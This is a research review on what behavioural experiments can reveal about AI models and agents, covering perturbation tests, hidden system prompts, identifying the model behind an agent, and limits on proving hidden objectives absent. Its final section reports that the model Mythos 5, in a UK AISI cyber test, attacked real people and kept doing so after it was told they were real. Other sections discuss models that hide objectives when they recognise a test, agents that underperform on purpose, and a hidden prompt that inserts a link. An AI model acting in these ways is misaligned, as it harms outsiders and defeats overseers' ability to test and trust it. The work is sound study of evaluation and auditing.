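Here m is the number of pixels moved, c the millimetres per pixel, f the frame rate, and κ a fixed positive number. Each exponent θ measures how strongly the answer depends on one input. A model that measures correctly has an exponent of 1 for each input, and a model that ignores an input has an exponent of 0 for that input. The table shows the response ratios of four such models when each change doubles an input.

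| Model | θ₁, θ₂, θ₃ | Ruler relabelled | Frame enlarged | Frame rate raised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measures correctly | 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Ignores only the scale | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ignores only the frame rate | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Always gives the same answer | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Relabelling the ruler can show that a model ignores the scale, but it can't distinguish that model from one that always gives the same answer. Enlarging the frame distinguishes those two. Used alone, though, it can't distinguish a model that always gives the same answer from one that measures correctly, because the correct answer shouldn't change either. Even with both changes, a model that measures correctly looks the same as one that ignores only the frame rate.

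### Why three inputs need three changes

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so each response ratio gives one linear equation for the exponents. With doublings and logarithms to base 2, the equations are:

log₂(ratio after relabelling) = θ₂

log₂(ratio after enlarging) = θ₁ − θ₂

log₂(ratio after raising the frame rate) = θ₃

The design matrix contains the coefficients of these equations, with one row per change and one column per input. Here its rows are (0, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If a model's three ratios are 1, 2 and 2, the equations give θ₂ = 0, θ₁ = 1 and θ₃ = 1, so the model ignores only the scale.

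By the theorem, the ratios determine all n exponents exactly when the design matrix has n independent rows, meaning that no row is a combination of the others. Researchers therefore need at least n changes for n inputs. With fewer independent rows, some shift in the exponents always leaves every ratio unchanged. For example, if researchers only enlarge the frame, the ratio determines only the difference between θ₁ and θ₂, which stays the same when both increase by the same amount. Adding 1 to both changes the constant answer (0, 0) to correct measurement (1, 1).

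A larger change of the same kind doesn't help. Relabelling the ruler by a factor of ten instead of two multiplies both sides of its equation by the same number, so the equation still contains only θ₂. System identification has a similar rule that the input must vary in enough different ways.

One perturbation is never enough to show that a model uses all its inputs, but an incomplete set of changes can still show whether it uses a particular one, and the theorem gives the conditions for this. For a log-linear model, relabelling alone determines θ₂, which is enough to tell whether the model uses the scale. Enlarging the frame alone determines neither θ₁ nor θ₂.

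The restriction to log-linear policies matters more, because Khanbayov and colleagues prove that only these policies have response ratios that don't depend on the starting values. Suppose a model reports the average of the true speed and a fixed guess of 1 m/s. Doubling the scale raises its answer from 1 to 1.5 for a droplet falling at 1 m/s, a ratio of 1.5, and from 2 to 3.5 for one falling at 3 m/s, a ratio of 1.75. This model's average ratio would therefore depend partly on which clips the researcher chose.

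### What a model can score without looking

The researchers also ask the model how far apart the ruler's marks are, and count the answer as correct if it is within 10% of the distance implied by the ruler's labels. On the original ruler, the marks are 1/16 inch (1.5875 mm) apart. In the other two conditions, the ruler is relabelled to imply half or twice that distance. All three conditions are equally common.

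| Condition | Asserted distance | Accepted answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half | 0.79 mm | 0.71 to 0.87 mm |
| Original | 1.59 mm | 1.43 to 1.75 mm |
| Double | 3.18 mm | 2.86 to 3.49 mm |

The accepted ranges don't overlap, so any given answer is correct in at most one condition. A model that never uses the ruler can't adapt its answer to the condition, so any answer it gives has at most a 1/3 chance of being correct. Choosing among answers at random doesn't help, because the average of their chances is also at most 1/3. A model that always answers 1.59 mm reaches that limit, so the blind baseline is 1/3.

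In general, the blind baseline is the share of the most common condition. If half of the clips had the original ruler, it would be 1/2. This simple rule depends on two requirements:

- The accepted ranges must stay apart. If the researchers added a fourth equally common condition with marks 1.83 mm apart, an answer of 1.7 mm would be correct there and for the original ruler, which would raise the baseline from 1/4 to 1/2.
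- Nothing else the model sees may reveal the condition. If the relabelled clips were slightly darker, a model could choose the right answer from the brightness and never look at the ruler.

The usual check is to retest one model without the input, which measures how well that model does blind. The calculation instead gives the best score any blind model could achieve, without running one. Blind models can score well. Khanbayov and colleagues mention earlier research in which programs that saw only questions about a simulated building answered them as well as agents that moved around and looked.

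With 243 answers, a model would have to read the ruler correctly about 41% of the time to have an 80% chance of beating the baseline by a statistically significant margin. The answers come from only 27 clips, so they aren't fully independent, and the researchers estimate that the model would more realistically need to be correct 47% to 51% of the time.

### Results for three models

Khanbayov and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-VL-30B on the 27 clips, with three rulers and three wordings of the prompt. The models read the ruler correctly 0 of 243, 1 of 240 and 0 of 243 times, respectively. Qwen3-VL answered 1 mm every time and Gemini almost every time, while Qwen2.5-VL usually answered 0.5 mm. Neither value is correct for any of the three rulers. A blind model that always gave the same answer would score 1/3 if that answer matched one of the rulers and 0 if it didn't,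 so these scores don't show that the models did worse than blind.

Like the models, the researchers had assumed that the marks were 1 mm apart. They discovered the mistake because the speeds they calculated from the video differed by an average of 40% from those expected in free fall. With the right spacing, the difference fell to 6.7%. Qwen3-VL scored zero, but its answers would have scored exactly 1/3 if the marks had been 1 mm apart, so its score reflects the choice of ruler as much as the model.

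The speeds were no better. The table gives the average response ratios for Qwen2.5-VL, the only model that received all three kinds of change.

| Change | Correct ratio | Qwen2.5-VL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ruler labels halved | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| Ruler labels doubled | 2 | 0.81 |
| Frame shrunk to half | 1 | 0.91 |
| Frame enlarged to double | 1 | 0.81 |
| Frame rate halved | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| Frame rate doubled | 2 | 4.57 |

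Halving the labels gives an exponent of log 0.79 / log 0.5, or about +0.33, and doubling them gives log 0.81 / log 2, or about −0.31. No single exponent fits both, so Qwen2.5-VL does not follow a log-linear policy. The theorem therefore can't identify which inputs the model uses, even though the set of changes is complete. A second size of the same change would be redundant if the theorem applied, but here it showed that the theorem doesn't. I would include two sizes in any such test.

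On the original clips, Qwen2.5-VL answered 1.5 m/s in 54 of 81 cases and 3.5 m/s in 24. On the relabelled clips, it answered 1.5 m/s in 160 of 162. Halving and doubling the labels thus both shifted its answers from 3.5 to 1.5 m/s. The model may have reacted to the edited ruler's appearance rather than to the values on the labels. If the original clips showed the untouched ruler, redrawing the labels with their original values would test this.

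Its response to the frame rate is even harder to interpret. When the stated rate doubled, the average ratio was 4.57 but the median was only 1.25. The model clearly responded to the number in the prompt, but inconsistently.

A fixed answer can also look accurate if the test is lenient. The droplets' true speeds ranged from 0.54 to 1.23 m/s, and Qwen3-VL mostly reported 0.25 or 0.4. None of its answers was within 20% of the true speed, but 54% were within 75% and all were within 100%.

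The researchers then gave the models the scale as text, so they no longer had to read the ruler. Even then, no model responded correctly to both relabelling and resizing, so difficulty reading the ruler can't be the whole explanation. The models may also struggle with the conversion or the unusual prompt.

In another control, the researchers instructed each model to ignore the video and always report 1.5 m/s and the original ruler's true spacing. Every model complied in all 81 trials and scored exactly 1/3, higher than it had scored without the instruction. Khanbayov and colleagues conclude that the design cannot distinguish any of the three models from the same model told to ignore the video. That is too strong if taken literally, since Gemini's reported speeds varied a good deal without the instruction. But a model that ignores an input because it was told to and one that ignores it without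 being told to can produce identical ratios, and changing that input by a larger amount would not distinguish them.

### What carries over to agents

With agents too, one change that has no effect doesn't show why the behavior stayed the same. If a researcher deletes a note from the office agent's memory and the agent still books 15:00, it may have ignored the note, or it may book 15:00 whatever it reads. Another change that ought to alter the booking, such as making 15:00 unavailable, would distinguish these cases. It also helps to compare an agent with a blind baseline, which ignores the input. In the Lockbox simulation, a player that ignored every report and tried the joints evenly would have done about as well as GPT-4o did at the noise level where it did best.

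The number n carries over less well to agents. A droplet's speed is a product of three numbers, but a calendar entry has no logarithm, and an agent may combine its sources in any way. The same fact may also be available in two places, as in AgentPerturb's acquisition task, so removing it from one place at a time could suggest that the agent uses neither source. If the agent can combine facts in any way, researchers have to test all 2ⁿ combinations of n facts being present or absent, which is 32 for five facts. They can test fewer only if they assume that most facts don't interact, or hold some of them equal, as the shopping experiments did with ratings.

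Sometimes fewer than n changes are enough, because an agent's run produces a whole trajectory, while each droplet test produces only one number and so one equation. A researcher could change the room in the calendar and the colleague's name in the note at the same time. If the agent's message contained both new details, that one run would show that information from both sources had reached the message.

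In the droplet test, the researcher decides exactly what changes, but in an agent's run, feedback can cause one altered tool result to lead to many others, and the researcher no longer knows which of them made the difference. Feedback can also break the rule that nothing except the tested input may reveal the condition. An agent that never reads the calendar can still learn that a slot is taken when the booking tool returns an error, so its success would not prove that it used the calendar.

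Because an agent has memory, the same observation can affect it differently at different times. It may ignore an error message the first time and change its plan the second time. A response measured at step 3 is therefore weak evidence about the response at step 30, unless the researcher knows what the agent has stored in between.

### States that no experiment can tell apart

In 1956, the mathematician Edward Moore asked what a person could learn about the inside of a machine by feeding it inputs and watching its outputs. *Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) restates the problem for machines with a finite number of internal states. Each state produces an output, and the current state and the input together determine the next state.

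Some states are impossible to tell apart. If a machine has two states that both output 0, and it stays in whichever state it starts in, no series of inputs can reveal which state it is in, or even that it has two. Calude and colleagues call two states equivalent if they give the same outputs for every possible series of inputs. Merging all equivalent states produces the smallest machine with the same behaviour, and they prove that this machine is unique apart from the names of its states. Perfect experiments could therefore identify the smallest machine that behaves like the one being tested, but could not show whether the tested machine has more states.

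A subtler problem arises even when every pair of states differs in some test. The following machine has a light and two buttons:

| State | Light | Next state after button A | Next state after button B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Off | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | Off | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | Off | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | On | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the light is off, which means the machine is in state 1, 2 or 3. Pressing A sends both state 1 and state 3 to state 4, so no later observation can show which of the two the machine started in. Pressing B merges states 1 and 2 in the same way. Whichever button the experimenter presses first may therefore destroy the information needed to identify the starting state.

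The experimenter can avoid this problem with two identical copies in the same state, by pressing A on one and B on the other. If both lamps light, the copies were in state 3. If only the lamp on the copy given A lights, they were in state 1, and if neither lights, they were in state 2. Researchers who run an agent in their own harness can often do the same by saving a run, copying it and trying a different observation in each copy. They can't do this if part of the agent's state is on a company's server, or if an action has already changed the outside world.

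### Hidden system prompts

Whether this problem affects language models depends partly on how much of their input people can see. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) studies observability, a term from control theory for whether a system's outputs determine its internal state. The text in a standard language model's context window determines the model's internal computation. If the user can see all of that text, only one computation fits the record, though the user can't read that computation without the weights.

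This guarantee no longer holds when the provider adds a system prompt that the user can't see. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B 100 hidden prompts, each one token long, and compared up to 100 tokens of output. The largest group of prompts that produced identical text made up 35% of the prompts for GPT-2 and 20% for LLaMA-2-7B, although the internal computations differed.

When the researchers optimised the user prompt to reveal more about GPT-2's hidden prompt, the largest group of hidden prompts that the output couldn't separate shrank to about 1% of 1,000, or around ten. However, the optimised prompt was a list of numbers fed directly into the model, which an ordinary user of a closed-box service couldn't enter.

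These are small, old models, and a single stray token may have had no important effect. In a more worrying experiment, the researchers constructed a hidden prompt for LLaMA-2-7B that left the first sentence of its answer to "Are large language models dangerous?" unchanged, then made it add a link to a website. Anyone who stopped reading after the first sentence would have seen no difference from an ordinary model.

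The same can happen with any finite experiment. A machine with enough states can count its inputs, behave normally for a thousand of them and do something else on the next one. Researchers can rule this out only by assuming something about the machine, such as a limit on its number of states.

For agents, the hidden prompt is mainly a problem with finished commercial products. Researchers who write their own harness also write the instructions, although a provider could still add text.

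### Proving that a property is absent

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) apply this kind of reasoning to AI regulation in their position paper, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They compiled 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents from 2019 to early 2026, and argue that such rules increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives. They write that behavioural tests can't supply this evidence, because a model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one.

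They accept behavioural tests as enough to show that a capability is present and to put bounds on bias or on sensitivity to specified changes, but not to show that hidden objectives or deception are absent.

Even without concealment, finding no cases of a behavior only sets an upper limit on how common it can be. Khanbayov and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL how far a droplet had fallen, although the point of release was outside the picture. The model never invented a height in the eight cases they could score, but the 95% interval for the true rate still extends to 37%. With 300 cases and no invented heights, it would extend to about 1.2%, and that limit would apply only to questions like those in the test.

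Concealment is worse because more tests may not help at all. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden objective, and a test exposes 90% of the models that have one and never flags a model that doesn't. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 1%. If every model with a hidden objective recognised the test and behaved well, passing would leave the chance at 10%, however often researchers repeated the test. If half of them recognised it, the chance would fall to about 6% after one pass.

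Passing a test is evidence that a model lacks a property to the extent that a model with the property would have failed. I think the argument therefore depends mainly on how well models can distinguish tests from ordinary use. In the terms of the droplet experiment, whether the model classifies the situation as a test is another input. If researchers hold that input fixed, they can't learn whether the model depends on it, no matter how many other inputs they change. They can vary the signs that might reveal a test, but they can't be sure that doing so changes the model's classification.

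Some developers voluntarily let outside testers examine their models before release, and Seth and Sankarapu propose extending these arrangements to include evidence from inside the models. They cite a study in which simple classifiers, trained on a model's internal activity, detected 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Independent testers usually don't have the access this requires. Seth and Sankarapu also accept that such methods are not yet mature enough to be conclusive. A classifier trained on known kinds of deception may miss others, so a response it doesn't flag could still be deceptive.

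### What a capable agent's choices reveal

All these results concern what behaviour fails to determine. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that behaviour does reveal how an agent's environment works if the agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals that take several steps. Anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch what it does can recover a world model without access to its weights. A world model here means the probability that each action in each situation leads to each result.

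It works by giving the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a robot can try to open a stiff door, and each attempt succeeds with a probability p that the researcher doesn't know. The robot will make ten attempts and can meet its goal in either of two ways:

- It presses a red button first, and the door then opens at most r times.
- It presses a blue button first, and the door then opens more than r times.

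The researcher repeats the question for different values of r and records only which button the robot presses. When r is 0, "more than r" is very likely, so a capable robot presses blue. When r is 10, it presses red. If p is 0.7, the chance of at most six openings is 35% and the chance of at most seven is 62%, so the robot switches from blue to red at r = 7. The researcher can work out from that switch that p is between about 0.65 and 0.74. More attempts would narrow the range.

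Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for a failure rate δ. Whatever goal the researcher sets, the agent's chance of achieving it must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. If this holds for goals with up to n successive subgoals, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For p = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error bound is about 0.07. Raising the failure rate δ to 50% increases it only to about 0.09, so even a rather unreliable agent reveals a good deal about the probabilities if it can pursue long goals. But Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that cares only about the result of its next action can be optimal for all one-step goals while its choices place no useful limit on the probabilities.

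They also tried the method on trained agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's conditions. The recovered probabilities were still fairly accurate, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment and never chooses at random, neither of which is true of most language-model agents. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, but the failure rate must then be below 50%, because an agent that pressed either button with equal probability would reveal nothing yet always have at least half the best possible chance of success. The guaranteed maximum error also rises, for example from about 0.05 to about 0.07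 when p = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and goals have up to 201 subgoals.

The proof uses goals about the real state of the world, such as "the room is booked". Cifuentes warns that if a tool-using agent's goal is instead about what it observes, such as "the booking tool reports success", the agent can be optimal without knowing anything about the room.

This doesn't contradict Moore, because two agents with different internal workings can press the same buttons, and the method would then recover the same probabilities from both. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem shows only that the agent's choices contain the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. Failing to recover a world model also doesn't prove that the agent lacks one, since an agent may know how the door behaves and still choose badly.

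The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and rules that never change, and few people would give an office agent a task like betting on how often a door opens. But Kundu and colleagues' experiments with similarity scores showed that looking for the point at which a choice switches is practical. To learn how much an office agent trusts its booking tool, a researcher could offer the agent a slower alternative that works 50%, 60% or 70% of the time, and see at what rate it stops using the tool. The result would be informative only if the agent was trying to get the room booked, because an agent that was underperforming on purpose could switch at any point.

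## Identifying the model inside an agent

Researchers can test a method for identifying the model inside an agent by installing a known model, applying the method to the agent's behaviour without revealing the model's identity, and counting how often the method is correct. Most experiments on agents have no known answer to check against. For example, there is no record of how much an agent trusts its booking tool.

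Customers have a practical reason to identify the model inside an agent, because a company can sell access to a named model and secretly serve a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls this model substitution. Asking the model what it is isn't a reliable way to detect it. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked 25 models ten times each what they were, and only 20 of the 250 answers named the exact model. Claude Sonnet 5 answered GPT-5 every time.

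### Three pairs of coding tasks

In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) identify the model inside an agent from how the agent carries out small programming tasks. Their method, LIDAR, uses three pairs of tasks. Both versions in a pair require the same code change, but version B alters one condition.

| Pair | Task | Version A | Version B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verify | Fix a function that mishandles text made up only of spaces | No instruction about testing | The agent must run the tests and report the result |
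| Recover | Run the tests, then fix a function that recognises even numbers | The tests run normally | The first test run fails with a temporary error |
| Resolve | Make a function trim usernames and put them in lower case | The tests agree with the instructions | One test requires capitals to be kept |

In the third pair, the agent may not edit the tests and should follow the instructions if a test contradicts them.

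In one round of Verify A, DeepSeek V4-Pro inspected the file, edited it and replied. Kimi K2.7 read the file again after editing. MiniMax M3 looked up where else the program used the function and ran the tests. If all three repairs worked, a success rate would not distinguish the models.

### From trajectories to a match

A sample consists of six runs, one of each version, which LIDAR turns into 272 numbers. Of these, 144 each describe the run of a single version, such as whether the agent ran a test after its last edit in Verify A. The other 128 are averages and standard deviations over the six runs, for example of how often the agent repeated itself. Wang and colleagues leave out model names, response times and file paths, so the match must be based on what the agent did and wrote.

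They keep the values for A and B as well as the difference between them, because an agent that tests its work in both versions and one that never tests would both have a difference of zero.

For each model, the researchers collect 15 reference samples. LIDAR then gives every model a score for how well its references match a new sample:

score = log[ (1/n) Σ exp(−dᵢ² / 2t) ]

Here n is the number of reference samples, dᵢ is the distance from the new sample to the i-th reference, and t, which the researchers set to 4, controls how quickly a match weakens with distance. Before scoring, LIDAR moves each reference three-quarters of the way towards its model's average, so one odd sample has less influence. It then picks the model with the highest score.

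The distance scales each feature by how much it varies when the same model repeats the tasks. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 for the number of test runs and 0.5 for the number of files read. A sample that differs from a reference by 2 in both numbers is one standard deviation away on the first and four on the second, so d² = 1 + 16 = 17, and that reference contributes exp(−17/8), or about 0.12. If the sample differs by only 1 in both, the contribution is about 0.59. The full calculation also adjusts for features that rise and fall together, because one habit could otherwise be counted twice.

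### Known and unregistered models

Wang and colleagues tested 24 models from eight families in three harnesses, with separate references for each harness. The table shows results for LIDAR and Model Equality Testing, which compares the text of models' answers and was the best of three existing methods. The last two columns are from a harder test that included samples from models without references.

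| Harness | LIDAR, all models known | Model Equality Testing, all known | Registered models identified | Unregistered models accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenCode | 91.4% | 77.1% | 75.8% | 15.0% |
| OpenHands | 98.9% | 81.3% | 70.8% | 11.7% |
| mini-swe-agent | 96.3% | 66.7% | 73.0% | 12.3% |

With all models known, LIDAR averaged 95.5%, while guessing would give about 4%. The researchers chose the features and settings using OpenCode and OpenHands, then applied them without further tuning to mini-swe-agent, where LIDAR scored 96.3%. That result is the best evidence that they did not simply overfit the method to the first two agents.

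The harder test used 16 registered models, four others to set when LIDAR answers "unknown", and four more held out for the final test. LIDAR's balanced accuracy was about 80% in every harness. This is the average of the share of registered samples it identifies correctly and the share of unregistered samples it rejects. The rejection rate was measured on only four models, all related to registered ones. A model from a new family might be easier to reject, but the experiment didn't include one.

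Despite the 80% figure, most of the services that fail an audit could be honest. Suppose that 90 of 100 services run the registered model they advertise and ten run an unregistered one. At LIDAR's average rates, auditing each service once would fail to confirm the claims of about 24 honest services and would reject those of about nine dishonest ones. Wang and colleagues therefore treat "unknown" as a lack of support for the claim, not as evidence of substitution. Dividing the calibration data differently cut wrong acceptances to 2.5%, but LIDAR then identified only 59% of registered samples.

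### What the pairing adds

To find out which parts of the design matter, the researchers removed them one at a time and refitted the method on OpenCode and OpenHands.

| Data used | Correct, all models known |
| --- | --- |
| All six versions | 95.1% |
| Version A of each pair | 87.9% |
| Version B of each pair | 90.6% |
| Without the Verify pair | 92.4% |
| Without the Recover pair | 91.7% |
| Without the Resolve pair | 88.2% |
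| All six versions, averages and deviations only | 93.5% |

Using both versions together worked better than using either alone, but it also meant six runs instead of three. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of pairing. Running version A twice, for six runs in total, would provide the missing control.

The last row suggests that the contrast between A and B matters little. The averages and deviations were enough to reach 93.5%, even though they mostly don't show which version a behaviour came from. Altered conditions may still help by bringing out behaviour that ordinary tasks don't. Version B alone did slightly better than version A alone, and removing the pair with the contradictory test reduced performance most.

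### Preferences and repairs

CAPTA identifies the model by comparing the agent's answers to multiple-choice questions that have no right answer with those of known models. It doesn't need the agent's trajectory. When Yan and colleagues asked four models to choose an African animal, 20 times each, GPT-5.6-Luna always chose the giraffe and Kimi-K2.6 the lion, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose the elephant and Gemini-3.7-Flash the zebra. When they asked which animal was the most iconic symbol of Africa, all four always chose the lion, so that question could not distinguish them.

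CAPTA estimates how likely each model is to give each answer, then multiplies the probabilities over all the questions. Suppose a question offers six animals, and one model chose the giraffe in 45 of 50 reference answers while another never did. CAPTA adds one to every count so that a single unexpected answer can't rule a model out. The probabilities become 46/56 and 1/56, so an answer of "giraffe" favours the first model by 46 to 1. A second question that separates the models equally well would raise the ratio to 2,116 to 1, provided the answers are independent. With ten questions, CAPTA identified 25 models with 99.0% accuracy.

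*AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) studies how an agent handles errors. The agent is asked to pass a string that is hard to copy exactly, such as an identifier containing an invisible character, to a tool that accepts only strictly formatted input. If the call fails, the agent sees the error and tries again. AgentTrace records the outcome of the first call and the order of the repairs, then estimates how likely each model is to follow one kind of repair with another.

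With 50 strings, the method identified six models with 96.0% accuracy. The first outcome alone gave 66.8%, almost exactly what an auditor would get by always recognizing the model's family but guessing between the two Llama models or the two Qwen models. Adding the repairs raised accuracy within those pairs from 50% to 93% and 97%. For example, after the same initial error, Llama-3-8B often cut the string short and failed again, while the larger Llama-3-70B more often corrected the formatting. Counting the repairs but ignoring their order gave only 77.0% accuracy overall. All six models, including GPT-4o, are old, and newer ones may make too few such errors for the method to work.

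### Changes of prompt, tools and temperature

A signature is of little use to an auditor if it changes with every new system prompt. The three studies tested, to different degrees, whether signatures stay the same when the system prompt changes.

| Method | Prompt | Tools and harness | Temperature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIDAR | An instruction to hide the model's identity cost 0 to 5.6 points, with six models | New references for each harness | Settings fixed for each model |
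| CAPTA | New task descriptions cost less than 1 point, with seven models | Same references in four agents; 94.1% with ten answers, 99.7% with 30 | At 1.0, accuracy with five questions fell 2.7 points |
| AgentTrace | Above 94% with three system prompts | Tools and retry rules fixed | Accuracy remained high up to 0.8 |

LIDAR's separate references are a sensible precaution, because a reference from one harness can be useless in another. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared the action sequences of ten coding agents, using a measure that runs from 0 for identical habits to 1 for habits with nothing in common. The same model in two harnesses differed by 0.533, about as much as different generations of one model family (0.518). Only one model, Claude 3.5, appeared in two harnesses, and it is an extreme case because one of them, Agentless, follows a nearly fixed procedure.

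The harness affects CAPTA's answers less, but still noticeably. With ten answers, CAPTA recognised Claude Sonnet 5 only 67% of the time in the agent OpenClaw, compared with 90% to 100% in the three others. Yan and colleagues attribute the lower figure to a warning OpenClaw adds against trusting outside content. Asking each question three times raised the figure to 96.5%.

More answers don't help if the references were collected under different conditions. When the researchers sent questions in batches of ten but used references from questions asked one at a time, accuracy fell from 87% after one batch to 74% after three. With references also collected in batches, accuracy was 99.9% after three batches.

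### Auditing a real service

An auditor usually needs to know whether a service runs the model it advertises, and for this needs a trusted copy of only that model for comparison. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) offer the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendars, and record which one it picks. They repeat each of 20 choices 50 times and test whether the results differ from the trusted copy's by more than chance. The test distinguished all 630 pairs formed from 36 models. When the researchers added a system prompt without changing the model, the test raised a false alarm in 1 of 15 cases, compared with 10 and 8 for two tests based on text.

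*AgentProv* also reports an audit of nine services sold through the marketplace OpenRouter. Its own test accepted seven of them, and Model Equality Testing accepted one. Only the providers know which models those services were running, so we can't tell from these results which test was right.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 resellers of well-known models and audited 24 of their services. Eleven of the 24 failed an identity check. According to the paper, a match with another model supports a finding of substitution but doesn't prove it. Subtler changes are harder to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found that text-based tests need many queries and still miss some substitutions, and Wang and colleagues tested LIDAR only on distinct models, not on compressed copies of the same model.

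An audit also has to specify exactly what claim it is testing. A provider that adds a hidden system prompt still serves the model it advertises, although the agent may behave differently. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, separate the problem of identifying the model from that of deciding whether two conversations came from the same model with the same system prompt. They identified with 98% accuracy which of six models was answering, using a few turns of ordinary conversation. The second problem was harder. Given one matching and one non-matching pair of conversations, their method scored the matching pair higher 77% of the time.

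Cryptography can provide stronger evidence. According to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Платите за потужний ШІ, а отримуєте дешевший* (2026), Anthropic has released FlashProve, which produces a proof that a particular set of weights generated a response. A customer can check the proof for 1,024 tokens on an ordinary computer in seconds. Unlike a behavioural audit, this method requires the provider to cooperate by publishing a digital fingerprint of the weights and generating the proofs.

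### A signature without an explanation

These results are consistent with the limits on what input-output experiments can identify. Picking one model from a list of 24 takes only about 4.6 bits of information, and LIDAR uses references instead of a theory of how the models work. For example, it can use Kimi K2.7's habit of rereading a file after editing it, as long as Kimi does this more often than other models. The match would be equally good whether Kimi was checking its work, had lost track of what the file contained, or was repeating a routine from its training.

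Finding out why Kimi rereads a file after editing it takes a different experiment. For example, a researcher could have the harness display the edited file automatically. If Kimi then stopped rereading the file, it had probably been doing so to get its contents. If it kept rereading the file, a fixed routine would be more likely.

LIDAR's evidence is spread across many features of an agent's behavior. When Wang and colleagues divided the evidence for each correct match among groups of related features, the largest group typically supplied 10% to 12%, and it took 25 to 31 groups to account for 80%. Some of these groups concern the style of the agent's replies, which may have little to do with how it makes decisions.

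In AgentTrace, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the first errors arise because models divide text into tokens differently. The more two models differed in how they divided a string, the more their failure rates tended to differ, with a correlation of 0.54. Tokenization can't explain the differences in repairs, since the two Llama models divide text identically but repair it differently.

Comparing signatures can also suggest where a model's habits come from. In Oderinwale's data, a model trained on the recorded runs of Claude 3.7 differed from it by only 0.25, about half the usual distance between models. *AgentProv* includes three Hermes models, which one developer made by giving three different base models the same further training. In its choice of tools, each Hermes model stayed closer to its own base model than to the other two, so the further training had not replaced the earlier habits.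 But further training can have a much larger effect. A Qwen3 model trained to reason at length was about 14 times as far from four other Qwen3 models as they were from one another.

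## Replaying a real incident with different facts

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, needed to explain why Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had acted against real people during one of its cybersecurity tests. Those people had nothing to do with the test. Repeating the incident would have been unsafe, so the Institute's researchers used a record of it to resume the run in a simulation. They gave the model different facts to see whether these would have stopped it.

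### The incident

UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In each run, an agent had to solve a security challenge in a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. The Institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, so the conditions differed from public use. In ten runs, the agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The Institute found no evidence of resulting harm.

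The rate for Mythos 5 is 21%, with a 95% interval of 11% to 35%. The true uncertainty is larger because the runs were not fully independent, as some agents found and reused material that earlier ones had left online. Some runs also had faulty instructions that seemed to leave no permitted solution. The Institute thinks the faulty instructions contributed to the behaviour but don't fully explain it, since agents also overstepped in some runs with correct instructions.

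In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real person's software project, and a human reviewer rejected it. The model referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. It may have had good reason to believe they were fictional, or it may have carried on despite evidence that they were real. In its August report, the Institute described the evidence on this point as mixed.

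### Resuming the run from an edited summary

A long run would eventually produce more text than a model can process at once. Before that happens, the harness has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary, a step called compaction. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, started from the summary that the model would have had just before its most serious act. In a replay, the summary is the model's only record of its earlier work, so changing a sentence in it is like changing what the model found out hours before.

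The researchers used each edited summary in two ways. In some copies, the model resumed the task for up to 50 turns, while another language model with no internet access made up the tool results. In others, the model answered a question about the person it was targeting.

They first replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones. They kept this change in every condition, so the experiment can't show how much the original wording mattered. They then added up to 16 clarifications, which fall roughly into six groups:

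| Subject | Example, paraphrased |
| --- | --- |
| Surroundings | The agent is on the public internet, not in a closed test environment |
| Identity of the target | The person's account existed long before the test |
| Link to the test | The account turned up only because of a coincidental keyword match |
| Usefulness | Nothing in the test network uses this person's software |
| Permission | The person is not an authorised target |
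| Consequences | The action would affect real people |

Some clarifications also removed details that Mythos 5 had cited as signs that the person was simulated.

The researchers ran each of ten models 25 times with no clarifications and 25 times with each even number of clarifications from 2 to 16, for a total of 225 runs per model. When a condition used only some of the clarifications, they chose them at random. They counted a run as continuing the attack if the model completed, attempted or prepared for a harmful action against the person. They did not count a run as continuing the attack if the model stopped but left its earlier actions in place.

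Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications, so telling it that the target was a real person unrelated to the test did not lower the attack rate. A small effect is possible, because the 95% interval for that rate extends down to 87%, but a large one is very unlikely.

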